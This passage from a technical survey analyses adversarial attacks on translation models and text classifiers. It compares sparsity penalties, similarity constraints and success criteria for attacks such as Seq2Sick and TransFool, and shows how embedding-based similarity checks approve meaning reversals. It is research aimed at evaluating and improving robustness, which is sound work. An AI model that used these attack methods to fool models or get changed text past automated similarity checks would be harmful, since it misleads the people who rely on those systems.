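Projection, the last of these steps, also undoes small changes. If the search measures straight-line distance, a vector that starts at its original token returns there whenever it moves less than half the distance to the nearest other token. In the toy example with the green witch, "pale" is 1.41 away from "green", so any move shorter than 0.71 has no effect. A shrinkage threshold of 0.5 raises the required move to 1.21. Projection would therefore restore many words even under a squared penalty, which raises the question of how much group lasso adds.

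Cheng and colleagues tested this in the first version of their paper, from March 2018, by removing group lasso from their keyword attack but keeping projection.

| Task | Words changed without group lasso | Words changed with group lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, two keywords | 15.6 to 16.5 | about 5 |
| Translation | 6.4 | 4.0 |

Based on average input lengths, projection alone changed roughly half the words in both tasks. Adding group lasso reduced the number of changed words by about two-thirds in summarization and by a little over a third in translation.

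This is good evidence that a penalty helps, but the experiment only compares using group lasso with leaving it out. A squared penalty would also pull changed words back toward the originals, and projection would then restore the ones that came close enough. The experiment doesn't show how much worse a squared penalty with projection would be than group lasso.

TWGA, the word-removal attack by Wu and colleagues, changes few tokens without penalizing the number or size of its changes. It starts by giving each original token a positive score and every other token a score of zero. A different token can replace the original only if its score, after random noise is added, becomes the highest at that position, so small adjustments usually have no effect, much as with projection. TWGA edited slightly less of the input than the adapted Seq2Sick, which shows that an attack can be fairly sparse without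 group lasso. TWGA's fluency terms and restrictions on replacements probably also help.

### The block-sparse attack on classifiers

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, used the same sum of lengths as a penalty in attacks on versions of the language model GPT-2 that they had trained to classify text. "Block-sparse" means that when the tokens' change vectors are joined into one long vector, most of its blocks, one per token, are zero. Their method follows the gradient of the loss and the penalty together, then projects. It has no shrinkage step, so the exact zeros come from the projection.

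The attack starts with a heavy penalty and tries a lighter one each time it fails, using weights of 10, 8, 5 and 2, each divided by the sentence length. The printed pseudocode again contains errors. It never resets its iteration counter, so a search that uses up its iterations at the first weight would never try the others. Its projection formula also selects the least similar token instead of the most similar.

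| Test set | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | topic of a news story | 94.8% | 0.4% |
| Yelp | positive or negative review | 97.8% | 1.8% |
| MNLI, first sentence attacked | whether one sentence follows from another | 81.7% | 3.0% |
| MNLI, second sentence attacked | same | 81.7% | 1.3% |

Some successful attacks change only one or two words. In a Yelp review that gave a restaurant "5 stars for history, 0 for food quality and flavor", changing 0 to 1 switched the label from negative to positive. In a news story, replacing "Linux" with "PC" in two places changed the topic from Sci/Tech to Business. In an MNLI example, the first sentence describes an amphitheater that stages rock concerts, and the second says that most rock concerts take place there. When the attack changed "Most" to "Many", the model classified the second sentence as following from the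 first. That answer seems reasonable for the weaker claim, so even a one-word change can alter the correct answer.

In experiments on AG News, Sadrizadeh and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalty. Raising it lowered both the token error rate and the attack's success rate, so the penalty affects the number of changes even without a shrinkage step.

### A penalty on angles

In their 2023 attacks on translation models, TransFool and the keyword attack, Sadrizadeh and colleagues replaced lengths with cosine distances. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between a language model's embeddings of the old and new tokens at position $i$, the penalty is

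$$L_{\text{sim}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-\cos\theta_i)$$

In the TransFool paper, Sadrizadeh and colleagues describe this penalty as an $\ell_1$ relaxation of the count of changed tokens. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of absolute values, and minimizing it tends to push individual numbers to zero. In their keyword attack paper, they write that minimizing the penalty "ensures that only a few tokens are perturbed".

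The description is accurate in one sense. Cosine distances are never negative, so their sum is the $\ell_1$ norm of the list of distances. But the attack adjusts embeddings, and each distance depends on the embedding in a way that removes the advantage of the $\ell_1$ norm. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the old and new embeddings, rescaled to length 1. Then

$$\|u-u'\|^2=1+1-2\cos\theta=2(1-\cos\theta)$$

so the cosine distance is half the *squared* distance between the rescaled vectors. The penalty is therefore of the type that spreads change over many tokens. Near zero, $1-\cos\theta$ is about $\theta^2/2$. Turning two embeddings by 0.1 radians each adds 0.010 to the sum, while turning one by 0.2 radians adds 0.020. This is the same two-to-one ratio as for the squared penalty in the table above.

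The penalty $1-\cos\theta$ has derivative $\sin\theta$, which is zero at the original token, so it does not resist a token's first movement. The shrinkage step does, because it requires a minimum gradient before a token can move. The penalty's pull is strongest at 90 degrees, so it mostly restrains tokens that the attack has already replaced with unrelated ones. The unchanged tokens are probably kept in place by projection, which returns most tokens to their originals in TransFool.

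TransFool's optimizer makes this more likely. It uses Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each component's step by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step, every component with a nonzero gradient moves by about the step size, which is 0.016. An embedding with 512 components therefore moves a distance of about 0.36, whether the token has a large or a small effect on the translation. Projection then determines which of these moves change a token.

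The $\ell_1$ description has some justification at the end of the search, when every vector belongs to a real token. If all replacements were equally far from the originals, the sum of cosine distances would be proportional to the number of changes, but so would the sum of squared lengths. Real replacements differ in distance, and three at a distance of 0.1 add less to the penalty than one at 0.4. The penalty may therefore favor several close substitutes over a single distant one, which could help preserve meaning but doesn't minimize the number of changes.

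The published tests don't show how much the cosine penalty contributes to sparsity. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues raised its weight in TransFool, the altered sentences became more similar to the originals and the attack succeeded less often, but they didn't report the number of changed tokens for this test or for the keyword attack. On the English-to-French Marian model, TransFool and the adapted Seq2Sick changed almost the same share of tokens, about 14%, although only Seq2Sick uses group lasso. This is consistent with the form of the penalty mattering less than projection, but the two attacks also differ in their losses and embeddings. A better test would run one attack twice, once with the sum of $1-\cos\theta_i$ and once with the sum of $\sqrt{1-\cos\theta_i}$, which is group lasso on the rescaled vectors up to a constant factor.

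### Fixed budgets

A penalty discourages each change but does not limit the total number. Cheng and colleagues kept $\lambda_1$ at 1 in all their keyword attacks, yet the average number of changed words on Gigaword rose from about two for one keyword to nine for three. They say in their abstract that the attack often succeeds "by changing less than 3 words", which is true only for one keyword. If they had allowed at most three changes, the success rate for three keywords would probably have been far below the reported 43%.

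Lowering the penalty after a failure has a similar effect. The keyword attack on Marian models tries weights of 10, 4 and 1 in turn, so it can change a sentence more if the higher weights fail. This raises the success rate, but an average over all the sentences then combines attacks made with different weights.

An attacker can instead fix the number of changes in advance. *HotFlip* limited its word-level attack to one or two swaps. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) applies the same idea to continuous changes by keeping only the longest change vectors and setting the rest to zero. Suppose three vectors have lengths of 0.3, 0.9 and 2. If only one change is allowed, this method keeps the longest vector at its full length. Shrinkage with a threshold of 0.5 would keep two vectors, shortened to 0.4 and 1.5.

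The 2019 method then turns each remaining vector toward a single nearby word. The altered texts had an average perplexity of 119.0, compared with 117.9 for the original texts and 122.5 for an earlier attack without either step. The method was meant for training text classifiers, so plausible words mattered more than attack strength.

A stricter limit on changed tokens makes attacks somewhat less successful. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (2023) caps the number of attacked tokens at $K$ to avoid changing the meaning too much, and finds that classifiers on eight datasets do worse as more words are attacked.

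Adjusting the limit to each text may recover part of the loss. *PivotAttack* (2026), an attack on text classifiers, normally adapts its limit on changes. Compared with a fixed limit of 0.1, this raised its success rate against an LSTM from 14.4% to 16.8% on Yelp reviews and from 47.2% to 50.6% on the film reviews in MR. The average share of changed words stayed at 1.4% on Yelp and rose only from 4.8% to 5.1% on MR.

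NMT-Obfuscator has the strictest limit of the attacks on translation, since it inserts exactly one token. With only one token to choose, an attacker could in principle test the whole vocabulary, which would take 58,100 translations for the Marian vocabulary mentioned earlier. This would show for certain whether any token makes the attack succeed.

The search used by Sadrizadeh and colleagues is far from exhaustive. It tries at most 100 tokens for each pair of sentences, one per round. They found that the success rate leveled off at around 100 rounds, which suggests that running the search longer would produce few more successful attacks. Still, a failed attack doesn't prove that no token would work.

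### Words, tokens and edits

Researchers count changes in at least three ways. Cheng and colleagues count changed words. TransFool uses the token error rate, the percentage of tokens the attack modified. Wu and colleagues use edit distance divided by the length of the original text. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

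The three counts agree when an attack only replaces one whole-word token with another. They differ when it inserts text or changes a word so that it splits into several tokens. The table uses "the green witch arrived", with one token per word, and assumes that the tokenizer splits the misspelling "wtich" into w, t and ich.

| Altered sentence | Words replaced or inserted | Original token positions that differ | Token edit distance |
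|---|---|---|---|
| the green wizard arrived | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| soon the green witch arrived | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| the green wtich arrived | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A reader would notice one change in each sentence, but a position-by-position count marks every token as changed when the harmless "soon" is inserted. Edit distance handles the insertion well but counts the misspelling as three edits, or 75% of the original length.

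Converting the tokens back into text can also alter the count. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) gives the example of an attack that produced the tokens "jui" and "cy", which form the word "juicy" but become "juic" and "y" when tokenized again. If the attacker had replaced only the second token, the number of changed tokens would rise from one to two.

The percentage of words an attack changes depends heavily on the length of the input. In translation, the non-overlapping attack changed only 3.5 words per sentence, but that was about 30% of the input. Yelp reviews averaged 157 tokens in the tests of the block-sparse attack, and at that length *PivotAttack*'s rate of 1.4% would be about two words.

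Reporting edit distance as a percentage of sentence length can make an attack look less sparse on a test set with shorter sentences. Wu and colleagues ran the adapted Seq2Sick on news sentences averaging 36 tokens and on web text averaging 23. Its edit distance was 14.6% on news and 26.2% on web text, but multiplying by the average lengths gives about 5.3 edits per news sentence and 6.0 per web sentence. TWGA's percentage was also higher on web text, at 13.8% compared with 12.2% on news, but its estimated number of edits was lower, at 3.2 compared with 4.4.

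BLEU overlap between the original and altered inputs is a poor substitute for counting the changed words, because it also depends on where the changes fall. Changes that are next to each other or near the end of a text break fewer of the word sequences that BLEU compares. On Gigaword, the non-overlapping attack changed slightly more words than the attack with one keyword (2.17 compared with 2.04), but its inputs had higher BLEU overlap with the originals (0.83 compared with 0.80).

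The average share of tokens changed also depends on which sentences are included. On the English-to-French Marian model, the adapted Seq2Sick changed 14% of tokens across all sentences but 25% in successful attacks. Since it succeeded on 27% of sentences, it must have changed only about 10% in the failures. The overall average makes Seq2Sick seem to change about as few tokens as TransFool, which changed 15% in its successful attacks.

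## Similar embeddings and similar meaning

A one-word change can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so limiting the number of changed tokens does not by itself preserve meaning. Attackers therefore also restrict which tokens can replace which, usually by favoring replacements whose embeddings are close to those of the original tokens. Closeness in an embedding space, sameness of meaning and fluency are different properties, and a change can have one without the others. Papers nevertheless often describe changes chosen this way as "similar" or "semantics-preserving".

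Two embeddings are similar if the distance or angle between them is small. Two sentences have the same meaning if a reader would learn the same thing from both. A sentence is fluent if it reads like ordinary text. If an attacker changes "withhold the drug" to "administer the drug", the new sentence is fluent and the two verbs probably have similar embeddings, but the meaning is the opposite. One attack by Michel and colleagues misspells the French "pourquoi" (why) as "puorquoi". Readers still understand the word, but the sentence is no longer fluent, and a word-based translator gives the misspelling the same embedding as every other unknown word.

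### Why opposites can be close

Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. "Hot" and "cold" both describe water and weather, and "Oregon" and "Quebec" can both follow "she lives in". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives this as the reason text encoders, which turn a whole text into a vector, assign high similarity to "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". Close embeddings are therefore better evidence that a replacement word fits the sentence than that it preserves the meaning.

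Researchers can build an embedding space that keeps antonyms apart. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested "counter-fitted" word vectors, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. They measured how well cosine similarity separates valid synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Cosine similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". A single vector per word cannot reflect which sense the word has in a given sentence.

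### The ten nearest neighbors

The simplest constraint is *k* nearest neighbors (kNN). Michel and colleagues allow each word to be replaced only by one of the 10 words with the closest embeddings in the translator's input table. In their French example "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (Why do this?), the unrestricted attack replaced "pourquoi" with "construisant" (building). With kNN, the replacement was "interrogez" (interrogate), which is related to asking questions, but neither altered sentence still asks why.

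With three substitutions per sentence, the average chrF similarity between the original and altered inputs was 73 to 78 with the kNN constraint and 69 to 74 without it, across two architectures and three languages. The constraint also weakened the attack, which lowered the chrF score of the translations by 15% to 21%, compared with 24% to 27% for the unrestricted attack.

ChrF counts shared characters, so it only approximates similarity in meaning. To check it, Michel and colleagues asked people to rate 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences from 0 to 5. A rating of 2 means that "some key information is different", and 4 means that the meaning is essentially equal but some expressions are unnatural. The ratings correlated more strongly with chrF (0.59) than with BLEU (0.42). Of the pairs rated 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF score above 78. The average chrF score for kNN is 78 or lower,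 which suggests that many of the sentences it altered did not keep their meaning.

Most of a word's nearest neighbors aren't synonyms. Chiang and Lee took words that the TextFooler attack had replaced in news stories and looked up the 30 nearest neighbors of each in the counter-fitted space. On average, 1.2 of the 30 were synonyms, and only 0.2 matched the word's sense in the story. Another 1.6 were other forms of the same word, and about 27 were neither. Some of those 27 may be acceptable replacements that the dictionary doesn't list, and a list of only 10 neighbors would leave out the most distant ones. But a translation model's embeddings don't have the adjustment for antonyms, so there is little reason to expect their neighbors to be better.

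Seq2Sick also uses the attacked model's embeddings, both to penalize changes and to find the nearest real word. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that words with close embeddings don't always have similar meanings. They ran a sentiment classifier on 500 news sentences before and after the attack and found that the sentiment changed in 2.2%, which they present as evidence that the attack preserves meaning. Sentiment is too coarse a measure for this, because changing "asia" to "lynn" or "ordered" to "jean-sebastien", as in the examples above, can destroy the content of a neutral news sentence without changing its sentiment.

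### How TransFool combines three terms

TransFool, the attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, has a separate term for each of its goals:

$$\min_{x'}\; L_{\text{ref}}+\alpha L_{\text{sim}}+\beta L_{\text{LM}}$$

The first term is the average log-probability of the correct translation, which the attack tries to lower. The second is the average cosine distance between old and new tokens, which restrains large changes more than it limits their number. The third is a language model's loss on the altered sentence of $k$ tokens:

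$$L_{\text{LM}}=-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P_{\text{LM}}(x'_i\mid x'_1,\dots,x'_{i-1})$$

This loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so it is a differentiable measure of fluency. It does not depend on the original sentence. "The most eager is Quebec" could have a lower loss than "The most eager is Oregon".

Sadrizadeh and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 20 and $\beta$ to 1.8. Suppose an attacker replaces one token in a 27-token sentence with a token whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.6, and the new token has a language-model probability of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the original. The similarity term rises by 20 × 0.4 / 27, or about 0.30. The fluency term rises by 1.8 × ln(100) / 27, or about 0.31, if the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same. The swap therefore improves the objective only if it lowers the average log-probability of the correct translation's tokens by more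 than about 0.6. A drop of 0.6 makes those tokens about 45% less likely, as a geometric average.

The attack changes the translator's embeddings, but the last two terms use a language model's embeddings. Sadrizadeh and colleagues therefore took a language model with GPT-2's architecture and replaced its embedding table with a linear layer, which multiplies each translator embedding $e_i$ by a matrix $A$ to produce the language model's embedding $v_i=Ae_i$. They trained the layer and the language model together to predict the next token in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and repeated this training for each attacked model.

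The layer can stretch some directions and shrink others, and this can change which tokens are close together. In this invented example, it multiplies the first component by 6 and leaves the second unchanged.

| Token | Translator embedding | After the layer | Cosine with "Oregon" before | Cosine with "Oregon" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | (1, 3) | (6, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Quebec | (1, −1) | (6, −1) | −0.45 | 0.81 |
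| Custom | (−1, 3) | (−6, 3) | 0.80 | −0.60 |

The nearest token to "Oregon" is "Custom" before the layer and "Quebec" after it. However, each token still has one fixed vector, regardless of the rest of the sentence. The similarity term compares tokens position by position and doesn't depend on how they combine.

TransFool minimizes this objective with the projected gradient search described earlier. To find the nearest token, it passes each moved vector and the vocabulary tokens' vectors through the linear layer, then chooses the token whose resulting vector has the highest cosine similarity to that of the moved vector.

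The fluency term affects only the gradient step, because the projection step chooses tokens by angle alone. The search stops once the translation's BLEU score is low enough. Neither this rule nor the success rule sets a minimum for similarity or fluency, so a sentence that has lost its meaning can still count as a success.

### Results on Marian and mBART50

Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked Marian and mBART50 on English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Chinese translation. They used 3,003 test sentences each for French and German, and 2,000 for Chinese. They measured similarity as the cosine between whole-sentence vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, and fluency as perplexity under GPT-2 Large. The table gives the range of averages across the three language pairs.

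| Model | Attack | Success rate | Sentence similarity | Perplexity | Token error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian | TransFool | 69.4–73.8% | 0.84–0.88 | 102–182 | 11.8–13.9% |
| Marian | kNN | 31.1–39.2% | 0.82–0.86 | 180–442 | 16.0–19.4% |
| Marian | Seq2Sick, adapted | 27.0–35.6% | 0.67–0.75 | 162–290 | 14.0–18.1% |
| mBART50 | TransFool | 57.5–62.9% | 0.83–0.90 | 75–135 | 7.8–11.1% |
| mBART50 | kNN | 27.3–36.0% | 0.85–0.90 | 160–375 | 16.6–21.2% |
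| mBART50 | Seq2Sick, adapted | 24.3–35.6% | 0.66–0.78 | 105–266 | 13.6–18.2% |

TransFool succeeded about twice as often as the other attacks. Its advantage over kNN in similarity is small, and on mBART50 kNN scored as high or slightly higher. TransFool scored higher in every case on two other learned measures of similarity, BERTScore and BLEURT-20, but often by only 0.01 to 0.04. The perplexity comparison is tilted toward TransFool because TransFool's objective includes the loss of a model with the same architecture as the one that measures perplexity, while the other two attacks have no fluency term.

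As with the share of changed tokens, averaging over all sentences makes attacks that often fail look better than they are. For the English-to-French Marian model, Sadrizadeh and colleagues also report results for successful attacks alone.

| Attack | Similarity, all sentences | Similarity, successes only | Perplexity, all sentences | Perplexity, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 0.85 | 0.83 | 182 | 230 |
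| kNN | 0.82 | 0.76 | 390 | 747 |
| Seq2Sick, adapted | 0.75 | 0.56 | 175 | 649 |

Seq2Sick appears to be the most fluent attack when perplexity is averaged over all sentences (175), but the perplexity of its successful sentences is 649, nearly three times that of TransFool's. Only the successful sentences matter, and on these TransFool is clearly more fluent than both other attacks. Seq2Sick's two figures cannot both be ordinary averages, because the 27% of its attacks that succeeded would already account for the whole 175. They may be geometric means.

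The success rate hardly depended on the translator's beam size, staying between 68% and 70% on the English-to-French Marian model for beam sizes from 1 to 6. Success rates for Russian and Czech were also similar, at 76% and 69% on Marian and 62% and 60% on mBART50. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues judged the translations with BLEURT-20 instead of BLEU, the attack succeeded on 73% of sentences, and the average similarity was still 0.85.

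Changing the weights shows that fluency and similarity are separate goals. Raising $\beta$, the weight of the fluency term, made the altered sentences less similar to the originals and the attack succeed more often, because it gives the search more freedom to find a fluent sentence about something else. When $\alpha$ was raised, the sentences stayed closer to the originals and the attack succeeded less often. The sentences also became slightly more fluent, probably because the originals were fluent.

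The choice of language model also affects the results. Training the model further on the English side of the translation data lowered the average perplexity from 177 to 152, but also reduced the success rate from 69% to 61%. Longer training on Wikipedia improved similarity and perplexity up to a point and then made both worse. Sadrizadeh and colleagues suggest that the model had become less suited to other kinds of text. They still used the version from the end of training in their main experiments, so an earlier version might have given better results.

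### What the language model's embeddings add

TransFool and Seq2Sick differ in many ways, so the comparison above doesn't isolate the effect of the embeddings. Sadrizadeh and colleagues therefore ran TransFool and kNN on the English-to-French Marian model with each kind of embedding.

| Attack | Embeddings that measure token similarity | Success rate | Sentence similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
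| TransFool | language model | 69.48% | 0.85 | 177 |
| TransFool | translator | 68.27% | 0.78 | 193 |
| kNN | language model | 32.13% | 0.85 | 247 |
| kNN | translator | 36.65% | 0.82 | 376 |

For the second row, they retuned the weights to reach a similar success rate, which makes the similarity scores easier to compare. This is good evidence that the language model's embeddings lead to more similar sentences when the attack succeeds about as often. With kNN, similarity improved but the success rate fell. The embeddings also affected perplexity much more in kNN than in TransFool, probably because TransFool has a separate fluency term.

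One printed example is a news sentence that begins "The most eager is Oregon, which is enlisting 5,000 drivers". With the translator's embeddings, TransFool changed this to "The most eager is Custom, which is enlisting Disk drivers" and replaced "biggest experiment" at the end of the sentence with "editions Licensee". With the language model's embeddings, its only change was to replace "Oregon" with "Quebec".

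Evidence from the keyword attack is weaker. Sadrizadeh and colleagues' version uses the same kind of linear layer and cosine penalty, but no fluency term. When the keyword was "guerre" (war), the altered sentences had an average similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for Seq2Sick. For the second-most-likely keyword, Seq2Sick scored slightly higher, 0.92 to 0.91. These averages include only successful attacks, and Seq2Sick succeeded less often, so the two methods' averages cover different sets of sentences.

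### From Oregon to Quebec

"Quebec" is a good replacement by two of the three standards. It is the same kind of place name as "Oregon", so its embedding in the language model is close to that of "Oregon", and the sentence remains fluent. But the replacement changes the facts, because Quebec is now the one recruiting the drivers, and "the country's biggest experiment" now seems to refer to Canada.

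Other examples in the same paper have the same problem.

| Original | After TransFool | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| overhaul the outdated system | overhaul the clearer system | a criticism becomes praise |
| state planning offices | city planning offices | a different level of government |
| Ms. | Mr. | a different gender |
| room S-2950E | room C-2930E | a different room |
| planners are experimenting | planners were experimenting | a different tense |

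The constraint makes an attack more likely to replace a place with another place and a number with another number, which usually keeps the sentence on the same topic and close to grammatical. It doesn't ensure that a description keeps its positive or negative sense, or that the new place or number is correct. In a notice that tells delegates where to send their names, for example, the room number is the most important part.

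The constraint also doesn't always ensure fluency. TransFool changed "what your husband said" to "with your husband said", and changed the name of the Monserrate sanctuary to "Interesserrage". It also produced "a unjustified attempt", because it can replace an adjective without correcting the article before it.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues argue that a translator should handle a medical text equally well if someone changes the patient's name, the diagnosis or the document number. This is reasonable, but a different diagnosis requires a different translation. The attack tests whether the model handles similar sentences equally well, even if their meanings differ. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also use back-translation to look for real translation errors.

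They also asked people to rate 90 sentences from the English-to-French Marian test on a scale from 0 to 100, with two volunteers for each survey. TransFool's sentences averaged 67.8 for similarity to the original and 66.4 for fluency, higher than those of kNN and Seq2Sick on both. Under the raters' instructions, a similarity score of 67.8 means that two sentences are roughly equivalent but some details may differ. This fits the examples, where the differing details are often names and numbers. The averages exclude sentences on which the two raters disagreed by 30 points or more, so they may not reflect the most doubtful cases.

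### Comparing whole sentences

Token embeddings ignore context, so an alternative is to compare vectors for whole sentences. TransFool's evaluation does this with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Chiang and Lee tested that encoder on news stories by replacing words with synonyms, antonyms or random words. Similarity fell at almost the same rate for antonyms as for synonyms. Even after ten replacements with random common words, similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. They compared only the text around each swap, and comparing whole texts gave higher scores.

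TransFool's scores of 0.83 to 0.90 are therefore weak evidence that it preserves meaning. The texts and encoder versions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The encoder can detect severe damage, as shown by the score of 0.56 for Seq2Sick's successful attacks, but it is much less sensitive to a change in one important word.

Newer encoders still have this weakness. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examines software checks that approve a rewritten text if its embedding is similar enough to the original's. One check in actual use required a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 and approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of these changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The 56 rewrites scored from 0.83 to nearly 1, and 15 faithful rewrites scored from 0.87 to 0.99, so a stricter cutoff would not have separated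 the two groups. The check did worst on changes to quantities and on weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should".

Frias traces the problem to wording. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it faithfully by changing most of the words. A score that mainly reflects shared words will therefore rank the reversal as more similar to the original than the faithful restatement is. Attacks that change few tokens automatically get high similarity scores by this measure, because their sentences share most words with the originals.

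For such attacks, the relevant comparison is between reversals and paraphrases that share the same number of words with the original. In these comparisons, the two best of nine encoder configurations ranked the paraphrase above the reversal 79% to 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. The encoder in the audited check was close to chance overall. A better encoder could therefore help, but only with a cutoff suited to sentences that share most of their words. The test sets had only 10 pairs in each category. A model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another scored 0.83 on the first set of examples but only 0.53, close to chance, on a second set written in a separate session.

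Embedding models detect some kinds of changes better than others. *Sentence Smith* (2025) finds that they often make errors on negations and antonyms, and make the fewest when a word is replaced with a more general one. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. The models ranked the right answer first 54% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Those built from large language models averaged 56%, and older types 51%. Matching a question to an answer is a different task from comparing two versions of a sentence, but the results suggest that changing a dose or room number would have little effect on a similarity score.

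Names may have a larger effect. In an example from *What is in a name?* (2025), most embedding models rated a story as more similar to one with the same character name and the opposite meaning than to the same story with different names. A sentence-level check might therefore be more sensitive to a change in "Quebec" than to a change in "administer". It would catch some changes of fact, but its score wouldn't measure meaning.

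Recent attacks still rely on such scores. Wang and colleagues report average similarities of 0.86 to 0.88 for their 2025 attack on commercial translators, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for TransFool. Given the results above, a difference of a few hundredths is weak evidence of which attack preserves more facts. *destroR* (2025), which presents a set of attacks on Bangla text models, enforces a minimum sentence similarity but warns that the score can overestimate how well very short texts keep their meaning.

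Some attackers now ask a language model to compare the sentences. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a language model rates their similarity from 1 to 10, and requiring a higher rating makes the attack harder. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) combines two embedding scores with a yes-or-no judgment from GPT-4o on whether the main claim is unchanged. To set the thresholds for the embedding scores, three people rated 200 pairs of claims. They agreed perfectly on whether the rewrites were coherent, but their agreement on sameness of meaning was only 0.61, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Sameness of meaning is therefore harder for people to judge than coherence, which limits how precise any automatic threshold can be.

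A language model used as a judge can in principle detect that Oregon and Quebec are different places, which a token-by-token cosine penalty ignores. But it may also rate two texts as equivalent because they look almost identical. *perturber* (2026), a service that rewrites text while trying to preserve its meaning, guards against this by also measuring edit distance to confirm that the text changed. That safeguard doesn't work for attacks that change one or two tokens, since their edit distance is small by design. For these attacks, researchers would need to test the judge on pairs that differ only in a name, a number or a "not".

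## When a changed output shows a fault in the model

Many attack papers compare the translation of an altered sentence with a reference translation of the original. There is a basic objection to this:

1. The edit changes what the source sentence means.
2. A good translator translates the sentence it receives, so its output changes too.
3. The reference still expresses the original meaning, so the new output scores lower against it.
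4. A good translator would therefore lose points as well, and a lower score doesn't show a fault.

The objection doesn't apply to attacks that preserve the meaning, such as misspelling "pourquoi" as "puorquoi". Even when an edit changes the meaning, as replacing "Oregon" with "Quebec" does, a good translator should change only the parts of the output that the edit affects. After that replacement, Marian's French sentence meant roughly that Quebec, which is part of the country's biggest experiment, has 5,000 drivers. The edit explains the new name, but not why the statements that Quebec is the most eager and that it is recruiting the drivers are now missing from the French.

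Researchers have responded by requiring the output to change more than the input, by trying to separate the two kinds of change, and by judging the new translation against the altered input instead of the original reference translation.

### Adding source similarity to output damage

Michel and colleagues propose that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. Let $s_{\text{src}}$ be the similarity between the original and altered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $d$ be the relative decrease in the translation's score, as defined earlier. The attack succeeds if

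$$S=s_{\text{src}}+d>1$$

This is the same as $d>1-s_{\text{src}}$, so the output's score has to fall by more than the input's. The table gives average results for three attacks on a word-based French-to-English LSTM, with three words changed per sentence and chrF used to score both the input and the output.

| Attack | Source similarity | Relative decrease in output score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
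| Any replacement word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| kNN (10 nearest neighbors) | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.93 |
| Character swaps | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.10 |

Character swaps pass in all 12 combinations of model (LSTM or Transformer), token type (word or word piece) and language (French, German or Czech), with sums of 1.03 to 1.10. The unrestricted attack passes in only one, with a sum of 1.01. kNN generally has the lowest sum, from 0.91 to 0.98, and never passes.

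An attack that changes nothing has a similarity of 1 and a decrease of 0, which sum to 1. The unrestricted attack's sum was 0.999, so by this measure it was on average no better than no attack at all. Some individual sentences may still have passed, since an average doesn't give the share that did.

Using a threshold of 1 assumes that a correct translation changes about as much as its source, which isn't always true. Changing "he is old" to "she is old" adds one letter in English, but the correct French changes from "il est vieux" to "elle est vieille". With the simplified chrF2 used earlier, the source similarity is 0.95 and the output score falls by 0.36, for a sum of 1.31, so a perfect translator would fail this test.

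The rule can also miss real errors. In one example from Michel and colleagues, swapping two letters turned "Juillet" (July) into "Jiullet", and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The new translation omitted the month and was ungrammatical, but the relative decrease was zero because the reference began with "This is", which the new translation matched better than the original translation did.

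### Which similarity score to trust

The criterion is reliable only if its similarity scores are. To choose a score, Michel and colleagues compared three automatic scores with human ratings of the French sentence pairs described earlier. They also collected ratings for 1,200 pairs of English translations and references. Two people rated each pair, and a third person settled disagreements. The third score, METEOR, matches words and gives credit for shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases.

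| Sentence pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French inputs, all attacks | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| French inputs, any replacement word | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| French inputs, kNN | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| French inputs, character swaps | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| English outputs | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

ChrF correlates best with the ratings in every row, although its lead over METEOR on the English outputs is not statistically significant. Its correlation is lowest for character swaps, the only attack that passes the criterion. The correlation there is 0.38, so chrF accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ratings. This may be partly because people gave most misspelled sentences similar ratings, which leaves little variation to predict.

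ChrF may also favor character swaps, as Michel and colleagues acknowledge, because a misspelled word keeps most of its characters while a synonym may keep none. When they measured source similarity with METEOR instead, kNN scored higher than character swaps for Czech and German, though not for French. The claim that swaps preserve the source better therefore depends partly on which metric is used.

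Burnyshev and colleagues use nearly the same test, subtracting output similarity from input similarity. If the old translation is the reference, this difference equals $S-1$, so an attack passes when the difference is above zero. The table gives the difference for their attacks on an English-to-Russian Marian model at the best settings.

| Score | Gradient attack | Random typos and swaps |
|---|---|---|
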